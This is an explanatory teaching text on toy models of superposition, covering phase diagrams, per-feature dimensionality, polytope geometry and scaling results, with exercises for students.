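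With six features, Chen and colleagues found that a hexagon has a lower loss (0.048) than a pentagon with one feature left out (0.069). The hexagon needs longer arrows (1.32) and a much stronger bias (−0.618), so it loses more of the weak signals, but this adds less to the loss than leaving out a whole feature. They found similar solutions for seven and eight features. But when they checked every number of features from 9 to 203 that isn't a multiple of four, they found no regular polygon containing all the features that satisfied their equations.

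A student who trains the model with six features may well still see a pentagon, although the hexagon has the lower loss. Chen and colleagues never observed a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They also studied a Bayesian version of the model, which weighs all possible settings of W and b by how well they fit the data. It favoured the pentagon with fewer than roughly 600 training examples and the hexagon with more than about 700. The pentagon is simpler because it leaves the sixth feature's arrow and bias free to vary, and with little data this simplicity outweighs the higher loss.

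The shape in a student's plot depends on the number of features, how alike they are, how much data the network saw and where training got stuck. None of these factors has an obvious counterpart in a language model that would make the number five special.

### Does superposition need the ReLU?

In this exercise, the ReLU makes superposition possible, as the linear control shows. This depends on independent features and on a loss that counts the error on every output, so it isn't a general rule, though students can easily take it for one. The result can change when the features are correlated, as Prieto and colleagues showed, or when the loss is different.

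Two researchers tried the second in 2025, in about thirty hours of work that they describe as tentative. They removed the ReLU and gave the network 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Each training input had one target feature, with a value between 0 and 1, and nearly always some other features at values of up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target's output. All 100 features ended up with arrows. The researchers then switched on each feature alone, and for 31 of the 100, the feature's own output was the largest. When they trained the network on inputs containing only the target feature, they could easily raise this number above 50.

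In that last case, when only the target t is active, its output is ‖W_t‖²x_t + b_t. The loss is therefore zero whenever every arrow has length 1 and every bias is zero, whatever the angles between the arrows, even if all 100 point the same way. If the arrows all have length 1 and point in different directions, a feature that is active alone has the largest output. The network gets a feature wrong when a nearby arrow is slightly longer.

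Other researchers objected that this loss makes the task unrealistically easy, because a network has to store features and also read them back with little interference. The objection is strong. Suppose 100 arrows of length 1 are evenly spaced around the circle and one feature is active at value x. The false signals on the other 99 outputs have a total squared error of 49x². Under the usual loss, a network that output only zeros would have an error of just x². One of the two researchers agreed that the experiment works only because the loss selects the target, but thought that real networks might have effective ways to handle a lot of interference.

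The experiment corrects the general rule. Overlapping directions are a good solution if something removes the interference or if the interference doesn't matter. In the standard exercise, the loss penalises every false signal and the ReLU removes the negative ones. In the variant, the loss ignores false signals, and the test picks the largest output, which is also a nonlinear step.

Some teaching material understates the role of the ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand*, a worked example with three features, says that the ReLU isn't necessary for storing features in superposition but helps to cancel negative interference. A matrix can represent three features as overlapping arrows in a plane without a ReLU, but the linear control doesn't learn to do this.

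Moving the ReLU from the output to the hidden layer would confine every hidden point to the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. No two features could then have a negative overlap, and nothing would remove interference from the outputs.

### A test with two features

A teacher can check whether students understand the pentagon by asking them to predict the network's outputs. Students take W and b from their own trained network and number the arrows around the circle. Before running any code, they write down the five outputs they expect, first when two neighbouring features are active at full strength, then when two features 144 degrees apart are. Students who have learned only that the pentagon stores five features will probably predict two ones and three zeros in both cases.

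After running the network, students should explain the false reading in the second case and find a single active feature that produces the same hidden point. It is the feature between the two active ones, with a value of about 0.62 regardless of the arrows' length. The follow-up question is whether a larger decoder could fix the mistake. Students who answer yes have not yet understood that the encoder has already mapped both inputs to the same point.

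The teacher can then set the same task for the cross. The network reproduces two perpendicular features exactly. Two opposite features at full strength cancel, so the network outputs nothing, but it doesn't output an absent feature. Only two of the six pairs among the four stored features go wrong, whereas all ten pairs do in the hand-worked pentagon. Students who have worked through both cases can explain why, at S = 0.8, the network does better by leaving out the least important feature.

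## Two features in one dimension: the phase diagram

The smallest toy model that can show superposition has two features and one hidden dimension. W contains only two numbers, w_1 and w_2, and both arrows lie on one line. Students can calculate the loss of each way of storing the features and predict the result of training before they run it.

### The experiment

When a network has many features of different importance, many things change at once as sparsity rises, so it is hard to tell why any one feature goes from dropped to stored. Elhage and colleagues isolated the effect by following a single "extra" feature. They gave feature 1 an importance of 1, then varied the importance I of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10 and the density p of both features from 1 to 0.01. (They call this density "sparsity", but a value of 1 is the dense end.) For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the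 one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine.

The result is a phase diagram with importance on one axis and density on the other. Each point's colour shows whether the network ignores feature 2, stores it in the same dimension as feature 1, or gives it the dimension to itself. When the features are dense, the network stores only the more important one, so the colour changes near I = 1. When they are sparse, a region where the features share the dimension lies between the other two regions, and it widens as p falls.

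### Deriving the boundaries

Elhage and colleagues compared the trained map with a calculation that considers only three solutions.

| Solution | W | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore feature 2 | [1, 0] | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Ignore feature 1 | [0, 1] | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Antipodal pair | [1, −1] | (1 + I)p²/6 |

For an ignored feature, the model's bias outputs the feature's average value, p/2. The average of x² is p/3, so the mean squared error is p/3 − (p/2)², or p/3 − p²/4. Multiplying this by the feature's importance gives the first two losses.

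Like the pairs in the cross, the antipodal pair makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². If x_1 = 0.8 and x_2 = 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are too low by 0.3. In general, each error equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, which gives the third loss.

If feature 2 is the less important one, the alternative to sharing is to ignore it. Sharing has the lower loss when

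(1 + I)p²/6 < I(p/3 − p²/4), or p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

This means p below 4/7 (about 0.57) for I = 1, and p below 0.16 for I = 0.1. If feature 2 is more important, the alternative to sharing is to ignore feature 1, and sharing is better when p < 4/(5 + 2I). At I = 10 the threshold is again 0.16, because only the ratio of the two importances matters.

The map has this shape because the loss from ignoring a rare feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p². Sharing therefore gives a lower loss once the features are sparse enough, however unequal their importances. At I = 10 and p = 0.1, for example, the network does better by making the important feature share a dimension, though students often expect it to have its own.

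The calculation also shows that the change is sudden. With I = 1, the lowest loss is continuous in p, but its slope drops from about 0.38 to about 0.05 at p = 4/7. At that point the best W switches from [1, −1] to [1, 0] or [0, 1] without passing through any values in between. Physicists call this kind of change first-order.

### What the three candidates leave out

The calculation compares only three solutions, but training can set w_1, w_2 and the two biases to any values. For example, a small positive bias slightly reduces the antipodal pair's loss compared with zero bias, because all its errors are underestimates. A trained network's boundary therefore need not fall exactly at 4/7.

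In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath left out the biases and solved the expected loss exactly for every w_1 and w_2. Many of the best solutions resemble one of the three candidates, though the weights can have somewhat different sizes. But when the features are dense and both are important, the best solution is unlike any of the candidates, with w_1 and w_2 both near 1/√2 and of the same sign.

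With these weights, both outputs equal (x_1 + x_2)/2. The network stores only the average, so the two features can't be recovered separately. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. For I = 1, its loss is p/3 − p²/4. This is lower than the p/3 loss from ignoring a feature in a network without biases, where the output for the ignored feature must be zero. It is also lower than the antipodal pair's loss of p²/3 when p is above 4/7.

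With biases, ignoring one feature also gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, so averaging only matches this loss at I = 1. When the importances differ, dropping the less important feature gives a lower loss than averaging, as in the linear control. Students who train the network with biases may therefore see the confused regime only near I = 1.

McGrath's solution also explains why the trained map looks blurred around the point where the three regions meet. As the sparsity changes there, the best weights can move smoothly from one solution towards another, whereas a choice among only the three candidates would make them jump. The change between the antipodal pair and the average, however, appears sudden.

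Training can also blur the diagram. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, McGrath found two separate minima of the loss, and sometimes training reaches the one with lower loss from a much smaller range of starting weights. If the nine remaining networks are split between the two minima, their average gives an intermediate colour that no single network has. Students can check for this by plotting w_2 for every run instead of the average. A smooth transition produces intermediate weights in single runs, while a mixture of minima produces two clusters.

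Stopping training too early can also produce wrong colours in the phase diagram. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a replication with 20 hidden dimensions, between 20 and 160 features, and sparsities up to 0.99. With 20 features, each could have its own dimension, so none should have been in superposition. Yet about 8% of the features appeared superposed at S = 0.95, and about 82% did at S = 0.99. The network learns rare features slowly because they appear in few training batches, so training that was long enough for dense features was too short for sparse ones.

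At p = 0.01, both features are zero in 98% of inputs. Before trusting that edge of the phase diagram, a student can train two features in two dimensions for the same number of steps. If the two feature vectors don't end up perpendicular, the runs are too short.

A more rigorous approach is to prove bounds on the loss without listing solutions. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds for networks whose activation is a power function. The bounds are tight when the features are very sparse.

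### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features and two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 have importance 1, and feature 3 is now the extra one, with importance I. They compare four solutions, and the formulas from the smaller case give each solution's loss.

| Solution | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ignore feature 3 | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Ignore feature 1 or 2 | p/3 − p²/4 |
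| Pair feature 3 with feature 1 or 2 | (1 + I)p²/6 |
| Pair features 1 and 2, and give feature 3 its own dimension | p²/3 |

For I below 1, the boundary is the same as before. For I above 1, it changes because the two less important features can now share a dimension, while feature 3, the most important, has its own. Feature 3 then has no interference, so sharing is better below p = 4/7 however large I becomes. This arrangement is impossible in the smaller network, which has only one dimension.

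Elhage and colleagues left out the triangle, in which all three features overlap. With unit arrows, zero bias and equal importance, its loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8, slightly more than the p²/3 of a pair plus a separate feature. Including it would not change the theoretical map. But the difference is small enough that a student's plot could show a triangle even if the code is correct.

### How feature values and the decoder move the boundary

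Shi and colleagues work through a version of the antipodal pair in which each feature is either 0 or 1. The hidden value is x_1 − x_2. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both features are active, and then it outputs two zeros, for a total error of 2. If each feature is active independently with probability p, the expected loss is 2p². Storing one feature and outputting zero for the other gives an expected loss of p, so sharing the dimension has the lower loss when p is below 1/2.

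This limit depends on what the network outputs for the dropped feature. If a bias supplies the average, dropping the feature costs only p(1 − p), and sharing wins only below p = 1/3. The same choice matters for features with values between 0 and 1. For equal importance, the limits are:

| Feature values | Dropped feature output as zero | Dropped feature output as its average |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | p < 1 | p < 4/7 |
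| Always 0 or 1 | p < 1/2 | p < 1/3 |

On/off features share a dimension less readily because a collision between two features at full strength causes the largest possible error. Removing the bias, or replacing the uniform values with ones, should therefore change the phase diagram, so these numbers are not general thresholds for superposition.

Shi and colleagues also use the example to show how much recovery depends on the decoder. They measure recovery by R², the fraction of a feature's variance that the decoder reproduces. With the ReLU decoder, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1, 0.99 at p = 0.01, and approaches 1 as the features become sparser. The best linear decoder has an R² of exactly 1/2 at every sparsity, because x_1 and x_2 each account for half of the hidden value's variance.

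The hidden value is the same in both cases, so a linear probe that recovers a feature poorly does not show that the feature is missing. A decoder with a single ReLU might recover it almost perfectly.

### Sharing as a division of capacity

The two-feature calculation works by listing solutions, which soon becomes impractical with more features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the hidden dimensions as a budget. Each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most m. Shi and colleagues point out that this capacity is the same quantity as the feature dimensionality D_i.

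The best way to divide capacity among features depends on whether extra capacity has diminishing or increasing returns. If the first tenth of a dimension reduces the loss more than the last tenth, the model minimizes the loss by spreading capacity across several features until a little more would reduce the loss equally for each. If returns increase, it minimizes the loss by giving some features a whole dimension and the rest nothing.

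Scherlis and colleagues calculated these returns exactly in a different toy model. The network has to compute a single number, the sum of v_i x_i² over all features, with fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The coefficient v_i serves as feature i's importance. This task tests computation with shared neurons, whereas the standard exercise tests compression and recovery.

In this model, whether features can share a dimension depends on their kurtosis, which for these zero-mean features is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Rare but large values give a high kurtosis. Features can share a dimension only if the kurtosis is above 3; otherwise each feature gets either a whole dimension or none. If a feature is active with probability p and, when active, is uniform over an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible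 when p falls below 0.6.

Their phase diagram has six features and three neurons, and one feature differs in importance from the other five. At p = 0.1, the formulas imply that this feature gets no capacity when its relative importance is below about 0.18 and a full dimension when it is above about 2.1. Between these values, its capacity is a fraction of a dimension and increases steadily with its importance. As p rises towards 0.6, this range narrows to a single point, where all six features are equally important. For denser features, capacity jumps from 0 to 1 at that point.

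So the sharp boundary around the sharing region in the standard exercise is not a general property of superposition. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, sparse features move in and out of sharing gradually, and only dense features jump. When they drew the same diagram for Elhage and colleagues' network, they found a large region where capacity stays close to 1/2, presumably because the features form antipodal pairs.

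### Changing the activation function

In another comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the phase diagrams "look quite different depending on the activation function". Some functions seemed to produce more polysemanticity than others.

Scherlis and colleagues later compared squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) in both their own model and the network from the standard exercise. In their own model, all three gave the same general shape, with a sudden switch for dense features and a gradual one for sparse features that included a region of sharing. The choice of model and the amount of crowding also made a clear difference. With six features in three dimensions, the network from the standard exercise made a feature share even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with five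 dimensions it did not.

A function that lets some negative values through removes less interference than a ReLU does, so the boundary should move.

### Adding a penalty on large weights

Elhage and colleagues trained without regularisation, an extra term in the loss that discourages large weights. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* adds such a term, λ(w_1² + w_2²), to a bias-free version of the two-feature network. Both weights add to the penalty when the features are stored as an antipodal pair, and only one does when a single feature is stored. Storing neither feature has no penalty, so it becomes a fourth candidate.

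When the two features are equally important, the loss is p²/3 + 2λ for storing both, p/3 + λ for storing one and 2p/3 for storing neither. At λ = 0.05, storing both is the best of these three options only when p is between about 0.18 and 0.82. Storing one is best between 0.15 and about 0.18, and storing neither is best below 0.15. When λ exceeds 1/12, storing both is never best.

With a weight penalty, making features sparser does not always favour superposition, although students can easily conclude from the basic map that it does. The penalty for storing a feature is the same however often the feature appears, while the benefit shrinks as p falls. For a sufficiently rare feature, the penalty therefore exceeds the benefit.

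The trained maps are noisy and don't match the theoretical ones perfectly. One likely reason is that a trained network can shrink its weights to intermediate sizes, whereas the candidates' weights are only 0, 1 or −1. Both sets of maps show the main effect, less sharing as λ rises.

### Three meanings of "phase change"

Researchers use the term "phase change" for quite different kinds of change. Elhage and colleagues mean a discontinuous change in the best solution as sparsity or importance varies. To see it, a student has to train many separate networks and compare how they end up, because no individual network changes from one phase to another.

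Chen and colleagues also use the term for the sudden drops in loss within a single training run, which they call dynamical transitions. They distinguish these from Bayesian transitions, such as the switch from pentagon to hexagon, which occur as the number of training examples N increases. The Bayesian version of the model favours whichever arrangement has the lowest value of, roughly,

N × loss + complexity × log N.

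The hexagon's complexity is 8.5 and the pentagon's is 7, because the hexagon fixes three more numbers and each adds one half. The loss term grows faster with N than the complexity term, so the hexagon is favored once there is enough data.

Chen and colleagues propose that every sudden change in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition. Their calculations support this for most of the changes they saw in the toy model and are inconclusive for two. The reverse does not seem to hold, because the Bayesian transition from pentagon to hexagon never appeared in their training runs. Joe Emerson chose an extension of this work as his project in a 2024 course on AI alignment, and the course's organisers recommend it to people who want to learn the underlying theory.

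Statistical physics usually defines a phase transition more strictly, as a point where a system's free energy stops being a mathematically smooth function (*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, 2025). This can happen only in the limit of infinitely many components. The two-feature network still has a sharp boundary because the calculation takes the lower of two smooth loss curves, which produces a kink where they cross, whatever the system's size. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) comes closer to the physics definition with a toy model of 10,000 features, which moves from storing some features to storing all of them as it gets wider.

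The vocabulary has since spread to research on language models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that training time, learning rate or model size can take the place of temperature. In the toy model, I and p stay fixed during a training run, so the network's position on the phase diagram never changes. A sudden drop in the loss curve, which a student could easily mistake for crossing a line on the diagram, happens because training has left one arrangement for a better one.

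### Could there be a phase diagram for a language model?

Nobody appears to have drawn this kind of phase diagram for the features of a language model. Guo and colleagues' diagram is also for the toy model. To place a language model's feature on such a diagram, researchers would have to measure its density and importance, which requires first knowing what the feature is.

Shi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to their definition of superposition, which takes the feature directions as given. For a trained language model, researchers have to hypothesize how properties of the text relate to the activations, then estimate each direction. An error in either step would put points in the wrong place on the map or give them the wrong colour.

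A feature that the model ignores has no direction, so a search through the activations can't find it. If researchers mapped only the features they had found inside the model, the region of ignored features would be almost empty, however many features the model had dropped.

A more practical experiment would be to plant a feature by inventing a fact and training many copies of a small language model on text that includes it at different frequencies. Researchers could vary the fact's importance by changing how many later words depend on it. They would know whether the feature was in the data even if the model didn't learn it.

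Researchers would still find it hard to tell whether the model had stored the fact in a shared direction or a dedicated dimension. A linear probe might recover the fact poorly even if a nonlinear decoder could read it well, as with the antipodal pair. They would also have to know which of the model's other features overlap with the planted one, which is difficult because nobody chose those other features.

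## Many features at once: heat maps, fractions of a dimension and polytopes

With 20 features in five hidden dimensions, students can no longer draw the arrows, so they plot the matrix WᵀW as a 20-by-20 heat map. The colour of the square in row i and column j shows the overlap W_i · W_j. Because the output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), column j also shows each output's value before the bias and ReLU when only feature j is active, with value 1. Feature i has importance 0.7^i, so the features run from most to least important.

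### Reading the heat map

The squares on the diagonal of the heat map show ‖W_i‖², which is about 1 for a feature the network stores and about 0 for one it drops. The other squares show interference between features. When the features are dense, the map has only five bright squares, at the top left, like the map of the linear control.

When the features are sparser, other patterns appear. An antipodal pair gives two ones on the diagonal and a −1 in each of the two off-diagonal squares where the pair's rows and columns cross. A triangle gives three ones and six squares of −1/2. When Elhage and colleagues trained a larger network with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i, they got essentially the same picture.

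Two numbers per feature summarise the map. The length ‖W_i‖ shows whether the network stores the feature. The sum Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, shows whether the feature shares its direction with others. The sum is zero if it doesn't. If the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate W_i as strongly as feature i itself does, according to Elhage and colleagues.

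Squaring discards the sign, however. Each feature in an antipodal pair has a sum of 1, even though the ReLU removes its partner's interference. The sum would also be 1 if both arrows pointed the same way, but then the network could not tell the features apart. Students therefore need the map's colours, which show the sign, as well as the sums.

The order of the features can also make a heat map misleading. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the remaining axis. If the features are listed in this order, the heat map has two blocks. Shuffling the list scatters the blocks without moving any of the arrows. In the 20-feature network, the features are listed by importance, so the members of a pair can be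 far apart on the map.

Ivanov and colleagues avoid this problem by studying WWᵀ, a matrix with one row and one column per hidden dimension, which doesn't depend on the order of the features. In their example it has 3/2, 3/2 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two entries of 3/2 come from the triangle, which has three features in two dimensions, and the 2 comes from the pair, which has two features in one dimension.

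### Dimensions per feature

To see which shapes appear when no feature is special, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at many levels of sparsity. They first measured the average number of dimensions per stored feature,

D* = m / ‖W‖²_F,

where ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W. This equals the sum of the squared arrow lengths, so it roughly counts the stored features if each of their arrows has a length of about 1.

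As the features become sparser, D* falls unevenly. It stays near 1 for a while, with about 30 features stored, and then near 1/2 over a wide range, with about 60 stored in antipodal pairs. The exact values n = 400 and m = 30 matter little. As long as n is much larger than m, adding features changes almost nothing, and doubling m doubles the number of features stored.

D* is only a rough count because it depends on the arrows' lengths. The best pentagon for very sparse features has arrows of length 1.17, so a network made only of such pentagons would have a D* of 0.29, even though each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons not to use the inverse of D* as a measure of superposition in real networks. It is sensitive to scale, and calculating it requires W, a matrix with one column per true feature,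 which nobody has for a real network.

### Fractions of a dimension

An average can hide very different features, so Elhage and colleagues also defined a dimensionality for each one:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network stores feature i. The denominator adds up how much every feature, including i itself, extends along i's direction. Lengthening all the arrows by the same factor multiplies both by the same amount, so D_i doesn't have D*'s problem with the pentagon.

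For arrows of length 1, D_i = 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with the other features. In an antipodal pair, the only overlap is −1, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, both overlaps are −1/2, so D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In a pentagon, the two neighbours contribute 2 × 0.309² = 0.191 and the other two features contribute 2 × 0.809² = 1.309, so D_i = 1/(1 + 0.191 + 1.309) = 2/5.

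When Elhage and colleagues plotted D_i for every feature in every network, the points clustered on a few horizontal lines. Each line matches a regular arrangement:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 (three times) | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 (twice) | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) | 2/5 |
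| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.33 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −0.33, −0.81 (twice) | 3/8 |

Features that the network drops form another line at 0. There is no line at 1 for features with a dimension of their own. Elhage and colleagues explain that when features are dense, the network can represent any direction, including a mixture of features, just as well as it can represent the features themselves.

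In each row, D_i is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Students can use this to check their code, but D_i alone doesn't identify a shape. A cube and the antiprism in the table both place eight features in three dimensions, so both have a D_i of 3/8. D_i also doesn't measure how well the network recovers a feature. In McGrath's "confused" solution, the network outputs only an average, yet each feature has a D_i of 1/2, the same as in an antipodal pair.

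### Why the arrows form polytopes

The shapes in the table are simple polytopes, the general name for polygons, polyhedra and their higher-dimensional relatives. To see why they appear, Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active. When features are very sparse, the part with one active feature matters most. If the stored arrows all have length 1 and the biases are zero, the network minimises this part by making

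Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

as small as possible. Each arrow ends at a point on a sphere, and the sum increases when two points are less than 90 degrees apart. This resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to minimise their mutual repulsion. The difference is that electrons repel each other at any distance, whereas two arrows at 90 degrees or more don't interfere at all here.

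For example, each corner of the cube has three positive overlaps of 1/3, whose squares add up to 0.33. Each corner of the antiprism has two of 1/3 and two of 0.14, whose squares add up to 0.26. The antiprism therefore has the lower loss, although D_i is the same for both shapes. It is also the solution to the Thomson problem for eight electrons.

The same sum probably helps explain why antipodal pairs persist over a wide range of sparsity. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlaps with one another. A network with 30 dimensions can therefore store up to 60 features without interference when only one feature is active, and antipodal pairs reach that limit. Storing a 61st requires a positive overlap and a negative bias, as in the pentagon.

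But the hidden layer has 30 dimensions, and all these shapes fit into three or fewer. The network divides its hidden space into small subspaces at right angles to one another and puts a separate shape in each. Mathematicians call such a combination a tegum product. For example, the Thomson solution for five electrons is a triangular bipyramid, which combines a triangle around the equator with an antipodal pair at the poles. If its five features shared three dimensions equally, each would have a D_i of 3/5. The plot instead shows points at 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the antipodal pair, with no line at 3/5.

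Elhage and colleagues suggest that this division into subspaces helps because having many features interfere at once could greatly increase the model's error. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m for the sum of the squared overlaps among n arrows of length 1 in m dimensions. For 60 features in 30 dimensions, the bound is 60, or 1 per feature. Antipodal pairs reach this minimum by giving each feature a single overlap of −1, so all the interference is negative. If a feature instead spread the same total over all 59 others, each overlap would be about 0.13 in size, and some would be positive. The division also makes interference rarer. If every feature is active on 5% of inputs, a feature's antipodal partner is active on 5% of them, but at least one of the 59 others is active on 95%.

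This explanation depends on the loss and the activation function. In the squaring network that Scherlis and colleagues solved, features can form one large overlapping block in cases where the ReLU network forms several small polytopes.

### Why the fractions add up to m

In the trained networks, the D_i add up to roughly the number of hidden dimensions when the features are, in the words of Elhage and colleagues, "packed efficiently". The reason is easier to see with a related quantity, the leverage score. For arrows of length 1 that span the hidden space, let A be the matrix WWᵀ. The two quantities are then

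h_i = W_iᵀA⁻¹W_i and D_i = 1 / (W_iᵀAW_i).

The leverage score h_i is 1 if W_i is perpendicular to every other arrow, and it falls as other arrows cover the same direction. The scores always add up to m, because their sum is the trace of A⁻¹A, which is the m-by-m identity matrix. Guo and colleagues note that h_i is never smaller than D_i, so the D_i add up to at most m.

The difference shows up with just three unit-length arrows in a plane, two of them perpendicular and the third halfway between them. The first two each have D_i = 1/(1 + 0 + 1/2) = 2/3, and the third has D_i = 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2, so the total is about 1.83. The leverage scores are 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, which add up to 2. The D_i add up to less than 2 because the third arrow crowds only one direction, and the first two lie partly along that direction and partly along the less crowded one perpendicular to it.

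In a regular triangle, every direction in the plane is equally crowded, so D_i and h_i are both 2/3. Ivanov and colleagues prove more generally that if the D_i add up to m, each arrow lies entirely within a subspace where all directions are equally crowded. They then use the symmetries of such arrangements to classify the polytopes seen in earlier toy models.

Features can also be equally crowded without forming a small shape. Thousands of arrows can spread evenly over hundreds of dimensions, with D_i = m/n for each and only slight overlaps between any two. The D_i still add up to m, so students can't conclude from that total alone that their network formed polytopes.

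### Ten thousand features

Guo and colleagues studied the toy model at this larger scale, mostly with 10,000 features. They made all features equally important, drew active values uniformly between 0 and 2, and varied the width m and the average number of active features per input, Ē. They trained each network for 30,000 steps without weight decay.

To count the stored features, they used the participation ratio of the squared arrow lengths, r = (Σ‖W_i‖²)² / Σ‖W_i‖⁴. If k arrows have equal length and the rest have length zero, r is k. Unlike ‖W‖²_F, r doesn't change when all the arrows grow by the same factor.

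In narrow networks, they found *partial representation*, in which the features split into two groups even though they are all statistically identical. Features in the first group have arrows of substantial length, while those in the second have arrows of almost no length. As m increases, more features join the first group until the network reaches *full representation*, where every feature has an arrow of nearly equal length. Partial representation still involves superposition, because the networks always stored more than m features.

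The critical width where full representation begins grows roughly as Ē log(n/Ē). With Ē = 50 active features out of n = 10,000, this expression is about 265. The formula is only asymptotic, but it gives the right order of magnitude, since Guo and colleagues treat networks of width 350 and above as representing all 10,000 features. At width 350, that is about 29 features per dimension.

The formula comes from comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from storing it. Dropping it adds the same error whatever the width. Storing it exposes its output to interference, which increases with the number of active features and decreases with the width. Below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features, so it is roughly proportional to Ē and changes little with m. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, which grows roughly as Ē² and falls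 as 1/m.

Guo and colleagues derived these results without describing any polytope. They treated the interference on each output as random noise from a bell curve, with the smallest variance that the overlap bound allows. This approximation predicted the number of stored features well, and the loss almost as well.

In networks with full representation, the predicted loss was slightly too high because the real interference doesn't follow a bell curve. It has fewer large positive values than a bell curve would, which pass through the ReLU, and more large negative ones, which the ReLU removes. Negative overlaps give the small polytopes the same advantage. But this asymmetry shrinks as m/n approaches zero, so in a very crowded network the detailed arrangement of the arrows hardly affects the loss.

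Results from large networks are also easier to reproduce than the pentagon. When Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds, the differences between seeds in loss and in the number of stored features were too small to see on their plots.

Guo and colleagues then made some features more common than others. The network stores the rarest features last, so it must be wider to represent every feature, though its loss is lower. More common features get higher leverage scores and less interference. These results cover only independent features and one simple kind of correlation, in which every pair is equally correlated. Guo and colleagues have not tested whether the results hold for other architectures or losses.

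### Overlap and width in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared a similar prediction with real models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They asked whether superposition could explain why larger language models have a lower loss. Their toy model has up to 10,240 features, whose frequencies decline with rank, for example as p_i ∝ 1/i^α.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every training step, controlled the amount of superposition in these experiments. Positive weight decay gave weak superposition, where the network stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. A negative setting, which pulls every arrow towards length 1, gave strong superposition, where the network stores all the features. In the negative runs, the training rule itself helped to keep rare features, so those runs don't show that the reconstruction loss alone would have kept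 them.

With weak superposition, the loss depends on how common the dropped features are. If feature frequencies follow a power law with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For other frequency distributions, it may not follow a power law. With strong superposition, the loss falls approximately as 1/m for many distributions. When a network has many more arrows than dimensions, the average squared overlap between arrows can't be much below 1/m, and arrows that spread out evenly come close to this limit. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the squared overlaps, and with them the squared-error loss. The 1/m rule fails when the frequencies decline very steeply, because rare features with large overlaps then dominate the loss.

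For the comparison with language models, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature, so the vocabulary is a complete list of the features. They took each feature's direction from the language-model head, the matrix that converts the final hidden state into scores for the next token. The heads showed strong superposition, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

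This is good evidence of crowding in one part of a language model, but weaker evidence that overlap causes the improvement in loss. Shi and colleagues point out that measurements of the head don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network, and that a better test would change the interference and see whether the loss changes as predicted. Tokens are also a special kind of feature, because a model must give every token a score but need not represent a minor public figure.

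### What carries over, and what probably doesn't

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model, and the numbers from the language-model head support this. Liu and colleagues describe vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. With 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, D_i can average at most 0.08, far below the 3/8 of the antiprism, the most crowded shape in the table, so a head that stores all its tokens can't be a collection of the toy model's small polytopes. The 1/m rule also holds without polytopes, since random directions have squared overlaps of about 1/m.

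So the toy model gives students good reason to expect crowded directions in a language model, with less interference as the model gets wider, but no reason to expect triangles or pentagons. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, the polytopes all come from toy models, while the observations from language models include curved structures and concepts that take up several dimensions. This doesn't show that polytopes are absent from language models.

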